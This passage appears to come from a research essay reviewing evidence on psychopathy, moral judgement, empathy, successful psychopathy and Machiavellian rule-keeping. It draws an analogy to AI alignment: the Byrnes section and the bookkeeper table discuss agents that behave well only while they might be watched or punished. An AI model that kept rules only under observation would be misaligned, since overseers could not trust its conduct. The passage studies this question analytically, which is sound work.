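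Praise mattered most for the children at risk. When the adoptive mother gave little praise, the birth mother's history predicted callousness with a standardised effect of 0.24, where 0 means no relation. When she gave a lot, the effect was 0.01. *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* describes a related result from the same families. Fearless birth mothers tended to have fearless children who became more callous, but very positive adoptive parenting weakened this path. The project shows that inherited risk can have quite different results in different homes. It cannot show that praise would prevent psychopathy in adults, because the adoptive mothers themselves rated the children and few of these toddlers had severe problems.

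### Psychopathy as a strategy

In 1995 the psychologist Linda Mealey argued that a missing conscience may be a way of life that natural selection keeps in the population, rather than something that went wrong. Cheats do well among trusting people, but as they become more common, people grow wary and cheating succeeds less often. The proportion of cheats should therefore settle at a low level where they do about as well as everyone else. Mealey distinguished primary sociopaths, whose genes dispose them to cheat almost regardless of upbringing, from secondary sociopaths, who turn to cheating when poverty or a bad home leaves them less able to compete honestly.

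*Putting cognition into sociopathy*, a commentary on Mealey's article, objects that she says little about the mental processes involved. It points out that her two groups behave alike, so one would expect similar mechanisms to control their behaviour. A strategy needs some mechanism, and the one selection favoured could be a weak response to other people's distress. Blair's account of how psychopathy works and Mealey's account of why it persists would then both be right.

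High heritability fits Mealey's theory but does not establish it, since harmful traits can also be heritable if new mutations keep replacing those that selection removes. Simulations by Gavrilets and Richerson show that a few individuals immune to norms can persist in a model population. But psychopathy scores run smoothly into the ordinary range, which would not be expected if primary sociopaths were a separate genetic type. Counting descendants would be a better test, because if selection maintains psychopathy as Mealey proposed, people with the trait should on average have left about as many descendants as others did, at least in the conditions in which it evolved.

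### Innate social rewards

All the learning theories assume that a playmate's tears or a parent's frown already feels bad to most children. Steven Byrnes proposed an explanation in 2024 and has since expanded it. He compares the brain to a reinforcement learning system with a built-in reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* adds two social terms to this function. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" applies when the friend is thinking about you, and makes it feel good when they are pleased with you and bad when they are not.

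Byrnes thinks Approval Reward keeps most people honest when no friend is watching. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he argues that it responds to a person's thoughts as well as to what happens, so imagining a friend's disapproval is unpleasant. Ordinary reinforcement learning systems have no such term in their reward functions, and Byrnes expects future systems of this type to lack it unless programmers add it.

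Byrnes suggests that some sociopaths may lack Approval Reward. He derives this hypothesis from general principles of neuroscience and from everyday behaviour, and he calls the brain circuit behind the reward "putative". The part about sympathy is close to Blair's theory, so evidence for one would support the other. The part about approval has an obvious problem, because Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain why people seek status, and the Psychopathy Checklist lists a grandiose sense of self-worth as a symptom. People with psychopathy might have the reward in a weaker or altered form, or enjoy admiration for some other reason.

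Byrnes is also unsure how far Approval Reward can restrain people once they have nothing to fear. He says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. If most people's honesty works like this, it may depend on some chance of exposure, and could fail in someone powerful enough to rule that out. But he also observes that people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, even though a cartoon character cannot catch them.

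## Whether people with psychopathy know moral rules but are not moved by them

Hervey Cleckley compared psychopathy to colour-blindness. A colour-blind person can learn to say that grass is green without seeing what other people see, and Cleckley thought his patients used words like "good" and "evil" in much the same way. In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris traces the idea back to the 18th-century physician Benjamin Rush, who described people with otherwise normal minds who could not tell right from wrong.

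A different view, now common, is that people with psychopathy know that stealing is wrong but are not moved by that knowledge. Its best-known statement is *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010). If this view is right, people with high psychopathy scores should do well on tests of moral judgement and still show little concern for the people they harm, whereas Cleckley's view implies that they should do badly on those tests.

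### The moral/conventional task

In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel devised a test of whether children distinguish moral rules, such as the one against pushing people, from conventional ones, such as a school's dress code. An experimenter describes a child pushing another off a swing and asks whether that was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or if it happened at a school in another country. The experimenter then asks the same questions about a child who wears pyjamas to school. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children can tell the difference by their fourth birthday. They say that pushing is wrong even if the teacher allows it, usually explaining that it hurts someone, but that wearing pyjamas would be fine with permission.

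Blair gave this task to prisoners in 1995. He expected people who do not respond to a victim's distress to see nothing special about rules against hurting others. The psychopathic prisoners did fail to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, but they tended to say that all the acts were wrong even if an authority allowed them. Someone who saw morality as mere convention should have said that permission made all the acts acceptable. Blair suggested that the prisoners were trying to look reformed. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, notes that the same answers could mean that the prisoners regarded every rule as a moral one.

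In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012), Aharoni and colleagues asked 109 prisoners to pick out which acts on a list were wrong even without a rule against them. They told the prisoners that exactly half of the acts were, which removed the incentive to condemn everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

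Levy objects that the new format changed the question. To answer correctly, prisoners had to work out which acts most people condemn, which an anthropologist can do for a society whose morality they reject. Levy adds that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in answers, and that prisoners with stronger affective traits, such as callousness and lack of remorse, did worse. The experiment is good evidence that psychopathic prisoners know what other people think is wrong, but much weaker evidence of what they themselves think is wrong.

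The task has other problems. It relies on the assumption that moral wrongs are serious, harm someone and remain wrong whatever an authority says, but an act can have some of these features without the others. Levy points out that a pinch hurts but is less serious than blocking a motorway entrance at rush hour, and that boxers can give each other permission to punch. Turiel took some of the criteria from philosophers who had never agreed on what makes a judgement moral. The acts Blair asked about were also mostly schoolyard misdeeds, though his participants included murderers. Later studies asked adults about examples such as slavery and whipping, and the answers often did not follow the usual pattern, though critics dispute the methods.

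People can condemn an act regardless of what authorities say without lacking a conscience. In a study in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, orthodox Hindus said it was seriously wrong for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, and they treated this as a moral matter. Turiel replied that the participants believed these acts would harm the father's soul. On either interpretation, ordinary people can treat a rule as moral even if people elsewhere would not recognise it at all.

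### Moral dilemmas

Most other studies use one of two tests. In a sacrificial dilemma, people say whether they would harm one person to save several, for instance by pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. In the other test, people consider a problem such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and then rank possible reasons by importance. They score higher if they rank general principles, such as the value of life, above self-interest, such as the risk of jail.

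*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies of 4,376 people. The correlation between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgement was 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation in moral judgement. If both measures follow bell curves, about 54% of people with above-average psychopathy would also be above average in abnormal judgement, compared with 46% of everyone else.

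| Studies included | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| All | 0.14 |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 0.16 |
| Tests of moral reasoning | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Published | 0.18 |
| Unpublished | 0.03 (not significant) |

Even the small overall figure may be too high, because the relation was close to zero in the unpublished studies. The figure also depends on which judgements count as abnormal. Marshall and colleagues followed the usual practice of counting a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as abnormal, although many moral philosophers would defend the sacrifice.

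One of the unpublished studies in this analysis, a survey of 191 students, was published a year later as *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment* (Marshall, Watts and colleagues, 2017). It compared five groups of psychopathic traits with answers to two types of sacrificial dilemma. Only one of the ten correlations was significant, at 0.15. However, students with more selfish and manipulative traits tended to show less principled moral reasoning (a correlation of −0.29), and differences in verbal intelligence did not explain this.

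Total scores may hide some larger effects. *Rational, emotional, or both* reports that the four factors of the Psychopathy Checklist were related to moral decisions in contrasting ways, which could partly cancel out when researchers add the factor scores together. Marshall and colleagues found little sign of this in their 2016 analysis, but few of the studies they included had reported the factors separately.

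They also analysed questionnaires from 4,294 participants on which considerations people find morally relevant. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26) and fairness (−0.17), which is closer to what one would expect of people who care less about others. But they also gave less weight to purity and authority, so their lower concern was not limited to victims, and the correlation for harm was not significantly stronger than the others.

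Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, think the standard tests miss the real deficit because they cover causing injury rather than fear. They had 40 people rate how acceptable it would be to say things like "You better watch your back". Those with higher psychopathy scores found frightening remarks more acceptable, with a correlation of 0.35, but did not give significantly less weight to harm. Two further studies with purpose-built scenarios found a similar contrast. The idea fits Blair's theory well, but the samples were small, and the much larger analysis by Marshall and colleagues did find a relation between psychopathy and judgments about harm.

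### Judging an act and choosing it

Someone who knows moral rules but is not moved by them should give ordinary answers about what is acceptable and unusual answers about what they would do. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, gave 102 French students ten moral dilemmas and asked whether the proposed action was acceptable and whether they would do it. In one dilemma, poisonous fumes threaten 53 hospital patients, and the only way to save them is to divert the fumes into a room where one patient is asleep.

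Psychopathic traits predicted what the students said they would do, but not what they called acceptable. Each additional 10 points on the scale for selfish and callous traits raised the odds of choosing the sacrifice by about half. The estimated increase in the odds of calling it acceptable was about a tenth and could easily have been due to chance.

This is the most direct support for the common picture, but it is not strong. The effect on choice only just reached significance, and finding an effect on one question but not on the other does not show that the two effects differ. Nearly all the students were women, few probably had very high psychopathy scores, and saying what one would do in an imaginary hospital is very different from doing it.

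Tassy and colleagues also hoped to explain why earlier studies disagreed. They argued that psychopathic people had answered normally when researchers asked for a judgement and abnormally when researchers asked for a choice, and they believed that Cima and colleagues had asked for a judgement. But according to the methods section of the Cima paper, participants answered "Would you X?", which asks for a choice. The 14 psychopathic offenders answered this much like 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. The study was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Taken at face value, its results suggest that psychopathic offenders make ordinary choices in imaginary dilemmas, so they provide little evidence that these offenders do not care about moral rules.

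Sacrificial dilemmas also make it hard to tell why a person would push the man off the bridge. They might do it out of concern for the five people on the track, or because killing him does not seem so bad to them. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) describes a method for separating these motives, called the CNI model, which uses four versions of each dilemma. In two versions of one dilemma, a hospital director can stop a virus from spreading by giving an infected student a drug that will kill her. The virus is deadly to children and old people in one of these versions but causes only stomach cramps in the other. In the remaining two versions, the student will die unless the director lets her out of quarantine for treatment, which risks spreading the virus.

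If people's answers change with the danger of the virus, they are responding to consequences. If their answers change depending on whether the act would kill the student or save her, they are responding to a moral norm. C is the probability that an answer follows the consequences. If it does not, N is the probability that it follows the norm, and if it follows neither, I is the probability that the person prefers to do nothing. When an act breaks a norm but does more good than harm, as in the trolley case, the probability of choosing to act is:

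C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

If I is 0.5, a person with C = 0.5 and N = 0.4 would choose to act in the trolley problem 65% of the time, and so would a person with C = 0.3 and N = 0. Only the first person takes moral norms into account, but we could not tell this from their responses to the trolley problem alone.

Researchers have also used the model to compare people's personal standards with what they believe society's standards are. This comparison can help to distinguish people who do not know the rules from people who know them but do not accept them. The first group should misdescribe what society expects, while the second should describe it correctly but apply different standards themselves. On Levy's reading, Aharoni's prisoners could at least describe society's standards correctly, because psychopathy did not stop them from predicting which acts most people condemn.

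### Tests of empathy

If people with psychopathy know moral rules, the usual explanation for their conduct is that they lack empathy. In 2025, Larsen and three colleagues examined this claim by reviewing studies of people assessed with the Psychopathy Checklist. According to *When Does a Man Become a Monster*, Palo Alto University's summary of their article, the review covered 66 studies, 5,711 people and 1,672 statistical results, and 89% of the results showed no significant relation between psychopathy and empathy.

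The reviewers counted 182 significant results, while chance alone would produce about 84, or 5% of the total. The excess could reflect a real but modest deficit, but the reviewers suspect that many of the positive findings are false. A real deficit should show up more often in studies with greater statistical power, yet those studies had a slightly higher share of null results (89%) than studies with less power (81%).

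Counting significant results is crude because it does not estimate how large a difference is. The reviewers could not do a proper meta-analysis because more than a third of the studies had not reported the necessary statistics. Each study contributed about 25 results on average, so the total of 1,672 makes the evidence look more extensive than it is.

Many of the tests also measured something other than concern for people. Some required participants to name the emotion in a photograph of a face, which a successful fraudster might do very well. The review combined tests of understanding what others feel with tests of sharing their feelings. Theories such as Blair's predict that people with psychopathy will be good at working out what others think, so some null results are consistent with those theories.

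In a 2026 reply to the sceptics, Ava Green, a forensic psychologist at City St George's, University of London, argues that laboratory tasks are too narrow to show how people treat a partner or a rival when they have something to gain. She also shares the common doubts about self-report. Studies may also group different kinds of people under one label. Prisoners, for example, tend to score high on impulsiveness and rule-breaking, while people outside prison may be manipulative and remorseless without having a criminal record.

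Green also suggests that people with psychopathy may have some basic empathy but be able to switch it off when it suits them. This would explain why they pass the tests and still hurt people. But the idea would explain almost any result unless its supporters say in advance when the empathy should disappear. They could test it by giving people the same chance to help a stranger with different sums of money at stake, and checking whether concern drops more sharply in those with high psychopathy scores.

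The complaint that the tests are too poor to rule out an empathy deficit in psychopathic people is reasonable, but tests that poor cannot show that the deficit exists either. The remaining evidence is mostly the impressions of the clinicians who score the Checklist, and the reviewers cite research in which clinicians found lack of remorse and empathy difficult to score reliably.

Sackris goes further and argues that the search for a moral deficit rests on a mistake. If people use one general capacity to judge both moral and other questions, nobody can have a broken moral faculty and good judgement about everything else. This is a good objection to the colour-blindness comparison but a weaker one to Blair's account. Someone with sound general judgement could still go wrong mainly on moral questions if other people's pain had never affected them much.

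### Whether anyone can judge an act wrong and not care

Philosophers have long argued about the amoralist, an imaginary person who agrees that an act is wrong but feels no reluctance to do it. Motivational internalists say that such a person is impossible, because sincerely judging an act wrong involves being at least somewhat motivated not to do it. Externalists say that a person can make this judgement without caring about it.

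Psychopathy seems to give externalists a real example of people who make moral judgements without being moved by them. Internalists usually answer that people with psychopathy do not really make these judgements, and that when they call theft wrong, they mean only that other people call it wrong. Sackris lists several philosophers who hold similar views, including Michael Smith, who holds that psychopaths do not make moral judgements in the way others do, and Jesse Prinz, who thinks they lack moral concepts or have very different ones.

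This answer becomes circular if it treats a lack of motivation as proof that a judgement was insincere, because then no possible case could count against internalism. Levy avoids this problem by making a testable prediction. If psychopathic people merely track how others use moral words, they should deny that some moral rules apply to them when they are questioned in the right way and have nothing to gain from looking good. Internalists would find it much harder to account for someone who insisted in private that a rule did bind them, yet broke it without a qualm.

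The evidence does not include anyone who clearly fits the philosophers' description of a person who knows moral rules but is not moved by them at all. Breaking a rule does not prove that a person felt no reluctance. A thief can sincerely believe that stealing is wrong and feel some reluctance, but too little to outweigh the money. Most internalists can accept that. Psychopathic traits vary by degree, so studies are more likely to find weak moral motivation than none at all.

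### What is left of the argument from variation

Even if the sceptics are right that people with high psychopathy scores understand morality and feel for others about as well as anyone else, they would still behave differently. Green notes that Checklist scores help to predict reoffending and misconduct in prison, although the Palo Alto summary describes the link as moderate at best. Part of the link is unsurprising, since the Checklist counts past crimes and past conduct is a good guide to future conduct.

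Conduct is the best evidence of whether people have a moral constraint, so large differences in conduct still support the critics' reply to the optimistic argument, whatever causes those differences.

But the cause affects what kind of failure psychopathy illustrates. Critics worry most about an agent that calmly sees an advantage in doing harm and has no internal restraint. If the missing-conscience explanation is wrong, many people with high psychopathy scores may instead have fairly ordinary concerns that they neglect while they are angry, excited or intent on a reward. Newman's card players fit this description better, because they stopped losing more than other prisoners once they had to pause after each card. Such people break rules even when doing so does not benefit them, and they are poor evidence that human development often produces calm and ruthless agents.

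## Good conduct without the usual moral motives

Many people with strong psychopathic traits stay out of prison, and some have good careers. Psychologists call this successful psychopathy. They use the term subclinical psychopathy for elevated traits in people with no diagnosis and no related criminal record. These people matter to the argument from variation because some of them may follow moral rules with little of the guilt or concern that restrains other people.

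In the 1970s the psychologist Cathy Widom looked for successful psychopaths by advertising in Boston newspapers. One advertisement asked for "charming, aggressive, carefree people who are impulsively irresponsible". Smith, Watts and Lilienfeld (2014) report in *On the trail of the elusive successful psychopath* that 65% of the participants met the criteria for sociopathy, an informal term for much the same condition, and that several were business managers or investment bankers. But many also reported arrests or crimes. They were mostly troublemakers who had escaped legal punishment, so their careers are poor evidence of self-restraint.

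### What counts as success

Persson and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Social status as one key indicator of successful psychopathy*, found six definitions of a successful psychopath in earlier work: someone who has no convictions, is not in prison, has high social status, refrains from serious antisocial behaviour, is highly intelligent, or is a serial killer who has long escaped detection.

These definitions pick out different people. A rich fraudster who has never been caught counts as successful by social status and lack of convictions, but not by refraining from antisocial behaviour. If success means not being in prison, a burglar counts as successful once released. Convictions also depend on the police, the country and the type of crime. Persson and Lilienfeld recommend treating success as a matter of degree and looking for high status, little aggressive behaviour, or both. Research on moral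 constraints needs the measure of behaviour, because a high income does not show that a person refrains from harming others.

Psychologists have proposed four main explanations of successful psychopathy, and the studies behind them use different standards of success.

| Explanation | What makes the difference | How studies have defined success |
|---|---|---|
| Milder form | Successful people have less of every psychopathic trait | No criminal conviction |
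| Buffering | The traits are the same, but intelligence, good parenting or social class keeps them in check | Staying out of prison, or little antisocial behaviour later in life |
| Different mix | Successful people are bold without being very impulsive | A successful career or high social status |
| Compensation | Self-control grows to offset antisocial impulses | No new offences, being at college, or having a steady relationship |

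Psychopathic traits are continuous with the ordinary range, so many successful psychopaths may just have milder traits. But *Is the 'successful psychopath' a myth or reality?* (Levesque, 2015) describes a study of 29 people with psychopathic traits that does not fit this explanation well. Those with and without convictions differed only on certain parts of the Psychopathy Checklist, whereas milder psychopathy should produce lower scores throughout. With so few people, the study could easily have missed smaller differences.

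*Are psychopaths and heroes twigs off the same branch?* (Smith, Lilienfeld and colleagues, 2013) cites a ten-year follow-up of New England students in which high intelligence and high social class buffered those with raised psychopathic traits against later antisocial behaviour. These advantages probably protect other people too.

Persson and Lilienfeld's own data support a different mix of traits. Among 591 people, the bolder ones tended to have higher social status and healthier personalities, while the more disinhibited ones did worse on both. Meanness was associated with less healthy personalities. But a bold person can have a normal conscience. Critics object that boldness has little to do with violence or antisocial behaviour and may not belong in psychopathy. Those who would include it reply that psychopaths' charm cannot be explained without it. If the critics are right, some "successful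 psychopaths" are just confident people, and their good conduct needs no special explanation.

Compensation differs from buffering in one testable way. If self-control grows to compensate for psychopathic traits, people with more of those traits should gain more self-control. Buffering doesn't require a similar link, because intelligence can be a buffer for those who have it without being more common among people with strong psychopathic traits.

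### Young offenders who gained self-control

Emily Lasko and David Chester of Virginia Commonwealth University tested this prediction with data on 1,354 young offenders whom researchers had followed for seven years. The participants came from Philadelphia and from Maricopa County, Arizona, and courts had found them guilty of serious offences committed in their mid-to-late teens (*Testing the Role of Emotion Dysregulation as a Predictor of Juvenile Recidivism*). Every six months they answered questions about their psychopathic traits, impulse control and suppression of aggression, and reported any new crimes. Lasko and Chester counted participants as successful if they did not reoffend and as unsuccessful otherwise (Young, 2020, *“Successful” psychopaths learn to control their antisocial impulses*).

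Lasko and Chester fitted growth curves to the answers to separate each person's starting level from their rate of change. Teenagers who began with more grandiose and manipulative traits improved faster at controlling impulses and suppressing aggression. Ellwood (2021), in *Longitudinal study suggests greater impulse control separates 'successful' from 'unsuccessful' psychopaths*, reports that the link between these traits and improved impulse control was nearly twice as strong among those who did not reoffend, and the link with suppressing aggression was more than twice as strong. The pattern held when Lasko and Chester changed the number of new offences that counted as failure, and when they defined success as being enrolled in school.

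Lasko and Chester suggest that successful psychopathic people may develop self-control faster than their more prosocial peers but still end up with less of it. Some of this growth could be ordinary catching up, since people who start with less self-control have more room to improve.

Some of the teenagers may also have become less psychopathic. *Long-term stability of self-reported psychopathic traits in former at-risk adolescents* describes 203 people who had lived in youth welfare or justice institutions. Ten years later their psychopathic traits had fallen on average, and substantially in about a third of them. Someone who controls their temper better because they have come to care more about others is not compensating for a lack of concern.

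The direction of causation is also unclear. Self-control can keep a young person out of custody, but custody may hold back the development of self-control. Chen, Chiciu and Geleto (2026) used data from the same project in *Psychosocial maturity and institutional confinement from ages 15–22* and warn that a model with only one direction of influence may exaggerate the effect.

Everyone in the sample had already committed a serious offence, so the study concerns people who stop offending and may not apply to people with similar traits who never start. It also relied on self-reports, so a manipulative teenager who hid new crimes and learned to give respectable answers about impulse control would have looked like a case of successful compensation.

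Lasko, Chester and colleagues (2019) had earlier looked for signs of compensation in the brain. *An investigation of the relationship between psychopathy and greater gray matter density* measured the density of grey matter in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the side of the forehead that helps people hold back impulses. Among 80 adults in relationships of at least six months, psychopathy had no significant relation to density there. Among 64 students, those with more selfish and callous traits had denser grey matter, with correlations of 0.40 on the left side and 0.27 on the right after allowing for gender. Pooling the two studies gave correlations of 0.27 on the left and 0.22 on the right.

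Having a partner or a college place is a low standard of success, and without an unsuccessful group for comparison, the scans could not show how successful and unsuccessful people differ. Denser grey matter also may not mean better self-control. *Gray matter correlates of impulsivity in psychopathy and in the general population* lists four studies in which people with more impulsive and antisocial traits had more grey matter across the prefrontal cortex.

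The evidence from other scans is also unclear. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* cites evidence that unsuccessful psychopaths, but not successful ones, had lost grey matter. But *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population* reports that among 100 well-functioning adults, those with more callous traits had lower grey matter density in the same two regions where psychopathic offenders did.

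### Boldness and heroic acts

Lykken, who attributed psychopathy to a lack of fear, thought the same fearlessness could produce heroes. *Psychopathy and Pride* describes the idea that warm parenting or healthy self-esteem can steer a fearless child towards brave and useful acts. Such a child might behave well out of pride even if punishment and guilt have little effect.

Smith, Lilienfeld and colleagues tested the link between psychopathic traits and heroism with a questionnaire on how often people had done things like breaking up a fight in public or trying to resuscitate a stranger. To catch exaggerators, it also asked about feats such as pulling someone from the jaws of a shark. Among 124 students, fearless dominance, which is close to boldness, correlated 0.28 with heroic acts. An online survey of 457 adults also found a positive link, but in a second group of 119 students the correlation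 was only 0.11 and could have been due to chance. Impulsive and antisocial traits predicted heroism better in that group, and students who reported more delinquency also reported more heroic acts. People who get into trouble may more often be around when somebody needs rescuing, or they may exaggerate both their delinquency and their heroism.

By contrast, students who scored higher on coldheartedness, the trait closest to a missing conscience, reported doing less for charity in both groups (correlations of −0.33 and −0.49). In the second group, they also reported fewer heroic acts. Boldness may make it easier to help when helping is dangerous, but these results provide no evidence that indifference to other people has the same effect. An older study found that police officers and firefighters decorated for heroism scored near the average on most personality scales and well below it on thrill-seeking.

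### Psychopathic traits among managers

Popular accounts often put the share of psychopaths in senior business jobs at 3% to 4%, several times the usual estimate for the general population. Much of the support comes from *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010). Babiak, a management consultant, used the Checklist to rate 203 managers and other professionals whom seven companies had picked for management training. Eight of them, or 3.9%, scored 30 or more.

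Eight people are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the 203 had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%, and they came from Babiak's clients. Babiak was the only rater, although he discussed some scores with Hare. He left out two criminal history items that did not apply and scaled up the score from the rest, so a manager could reach a score of 30 with 27 of the remaining 36 points.

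Four-fifths of the managers scored between 0 and 3 on the 40-point psychopathy scale. When their scores were converted to the shorter screening version, their average was slightly below that of a community sample, though 3% of them reached the screening version's stricter cut-off, compared with 0.2% of the community sample. The study found no relation between score and rank (the correlation was 0.02), although two of the nine people who scored at least 25 were vice-presidents. A review in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, states instead that high scorers tended to hold higher positions.

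Colleagues tended to rate people with higher psychopathy scores as better communicators (a correlation of 0.33) and strategic thinkers (0.30), but as much worse team players (−0.71). High scorers also received worse performance appraisals (−0.41). The companies collected these ratings separately, but Babiak had interviewed managers and some subordinates before scoring people, so the same opinions may have influenced both the ratings and his scores.

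Larger studies also provide little evidence that psychopathy helps at work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples, with nearly 44,000 people in total, to study the Dark Triad of subclinical psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. People with more psychopathic traits performed worse at their jobs. *Aspects of psychopathic personality relate to lower subjective and objective professional success* (Eisenbarth, 2021) found that bold people felt more successful, while coldhearted people had less success by objective measures, including a year later.

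Landay and Harms, who reviewed the research on psychopathy and leadership, write for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath. They add that organisations are failing to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies when choosing leaders.

### Telling motives apart

Suppose a charity has employed four bookkeepers for ten years, and none has stolen any money. One cares about the people the money is for. The second is prudent and knows that auditors come every spring. The third wants to protect his reputation, and the fourth likes to think of himself as honest. Their records are identical, but they would behave differently if circumstances changed.

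| Would the bookkeeper leave the money alone? | Concern | Prudence | Reputation | Self-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors would catch and punish a theft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People would know, but nobody could punish it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody could ever find out | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Nobody could find out, and there is a ready excuse | Yes | No | No | Perhaps not |

Real people have mixed motives, so their behaviour will be less clear-cut. Prudence of this kind is typical of Machiavellianism, a trait marked by cynicism, strategic manipulation and following rules only when it is advantageous. A leader who controls the police and the courts is like a bookkeeper whom nobody can punish.

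A long record of good conduct can therefore be very weak evidence of concern. Suppose a caring bookkeeper would leave unguarded cash alone 95% of the time and a prudent one 20% of the time. Seeing a bookkeeper leave it alone once multiplies the odds that they are caring rather than prudent by 4.75. But if both would always be honest on audited days, a thousand honest audited days do not change the odds. The unguarded cash is a fair test only if the bookkeeper believes nobody is watching, since a prudent one who suspects a trap will also leave it alone.

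White (2013), in *Who cares when nobody is watching?*, asked 539 students how they tended to help others. Students with more selfish and callous traits were more likely to agree with statements like "I can help others best when people are watching me" (a correlation of 0.45). They were less likely to report helping anonymously (−0.19) or helping without expecting anything in return (−0.56). One would expect this pattern if these students helped for the sake of their reputation rather than out of concern for others, but White measured what they said about themselves, not what they did. Some of the questions asked directly about motives, so the strongest correlation partly shows that people who call themselves selfish on one questionnaire do so on another. The correlation for anonymous helping is a better guide, and it implies that these traits account for only about 4% of the variation in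 reported anonymous helping.

An audience also matters to people with narcissistic traits. Song, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 932 people for *I'm More Prosocial than Others* and found that narcissism predicted public but not anonymous helping. In two experiments, they used stories to put some participants in a narcissistic frame of mind. These participants gave more real money than the others when the donation was public.

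Economic games can separate generosity from prudence more directly. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse, and then neither gets anything. A purely prudent player should give almost nothing as a dictator but make a reasonable offer when the other player can refuse.

Gillespie, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games*, had 60 British students play both games with £10. On average, they gave about £3.85 when the other player could not refuse the offer and £4.65 when the other player could. This suggests most of the offer did not depend on fear of refusal. Students with more selfish and callous traits did not give significantly less in either game. But the group was small, few students scored high on these traits, and the other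 players were faces on a screen.

Gillespie and colleagues cite a study in which offenders with primary psychopathy, the callous and unanxious kind, gave less in the dictator game. They were also more likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game. A purely self-interested player would accept such offers, because a small sum is better than nothing. So even people who seem to care little about others do not always judge their own interests well.

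In another experiment, psychopathic participants playing a cooperation game cooperated less than non-offenders and earned more as a result. Mealey's theory predicts that this advantage would shrink if the same people kept meeting, because others would learn to avoid the psychopathic players. A callous person who thinks about the future may therefore cooperate with neighbours and colleagues for years.

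*Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports that people with more callous traits were less helpful, both in tasks where they could spare others harm and in tasks where they could work to earn something for others. *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* cites a meta-analysis that found psychopathy to be one of the strongest negative correlates of prosocial behaviour.

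These are differences between averages, and most of the participants had no known history of unusually good conduct. A closer test of successful psychopathy would give people with high scores and long clean records a chance to profit at a stranger's expense when they are sure nobody will know. If they took it much more often than other people with equally clean records, that would suggest prudence or concern for their reputation had kept them honest. If they did not, they might care more about others than their scores suggest, or value honesty for other reasons.

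## Machiavellianism and rule-keeping as calculation

A prudent bookkeeper leaves a charity's money alone because auditors come every spring. This way of keeping rules is typical of Machiavellianism. Like psychopathy, Machiavellianism varies by degree. *Angels and Demons*, an article about Machiavellian employees, notes that anyone may manipulate others at times and that some people do it more often.

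### The scale and the Dark Triad

Richard Christie and Florence Geis introduced the trait in *Studies in Machiavellianism* (1970). They asked people how much they agreed with statements based on ideas from Machiavelli's writings, such as that one should give one's real reasons only when it is useful. Their best-known questionnaire, the Mach IV, has 20 statements.

In one of their bargaining experiments, three people sat at a table with ten one-dollar bills on it. Any two of them could take the money if they agreed on how to split it, and the third got nothing. Each group contained a high, a middle and a low scorer on Machiavellianism. High scorers won $5.57 on average, middle scorers $3.14 and low scorers $1.29. High scorers were evidently good at bargaining, but players were free to drop one partner for another, so the result is weak evidence about whether high scorers would break a rule.

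In 2002 Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams grouped Machiavellianism with subclinical psychopathy and narcissism as the Dark Triad. Some psychologists have since argued that the three traits mostly express one underlying tendency, which they call the dark factor of personality, or D. People high in D pursue their own benefit and ignore, accept or even seek harm to others. In a related proposal, the traits fall at the low end of honesty-humility, one of six broad dimensions in a standard model of personality. People high in honesty-humility are sincere and fair, and do not exploit others even when they could. *The Dark Triad and Deception Perceptions* describes the Dark Triad as mainly a combination of low honesty-humility and low agreeableness.

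Questionnaires barely separate Machiavellianism from psychopathy. Across the five online samples in *Duplicity Among the Dark Triad* (Jones and Paulhus, 2017), scores for the two traits correlated between 0.50 and 0.59. Correcting for the imprecision of short questionnaires, which lowers correlations, gives roughly 0.7. Some critics would merge the two traits. Others would keep them separate, saying that Machiavellian people plan ahead while psychopathic people act on impulse. But both kinds of questionnaire ask about deceit and manipulation, so how people behave when the risk of punishment changes is a better test of the difference.

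### The calculation

Economists who study punishment multiply the penalty by the chance that the offender will have to pay it. Kliemann (2008) calls the result the expected punishment. A person who keeps rules purely by calculation complies when

chance of detection × penalty > gain

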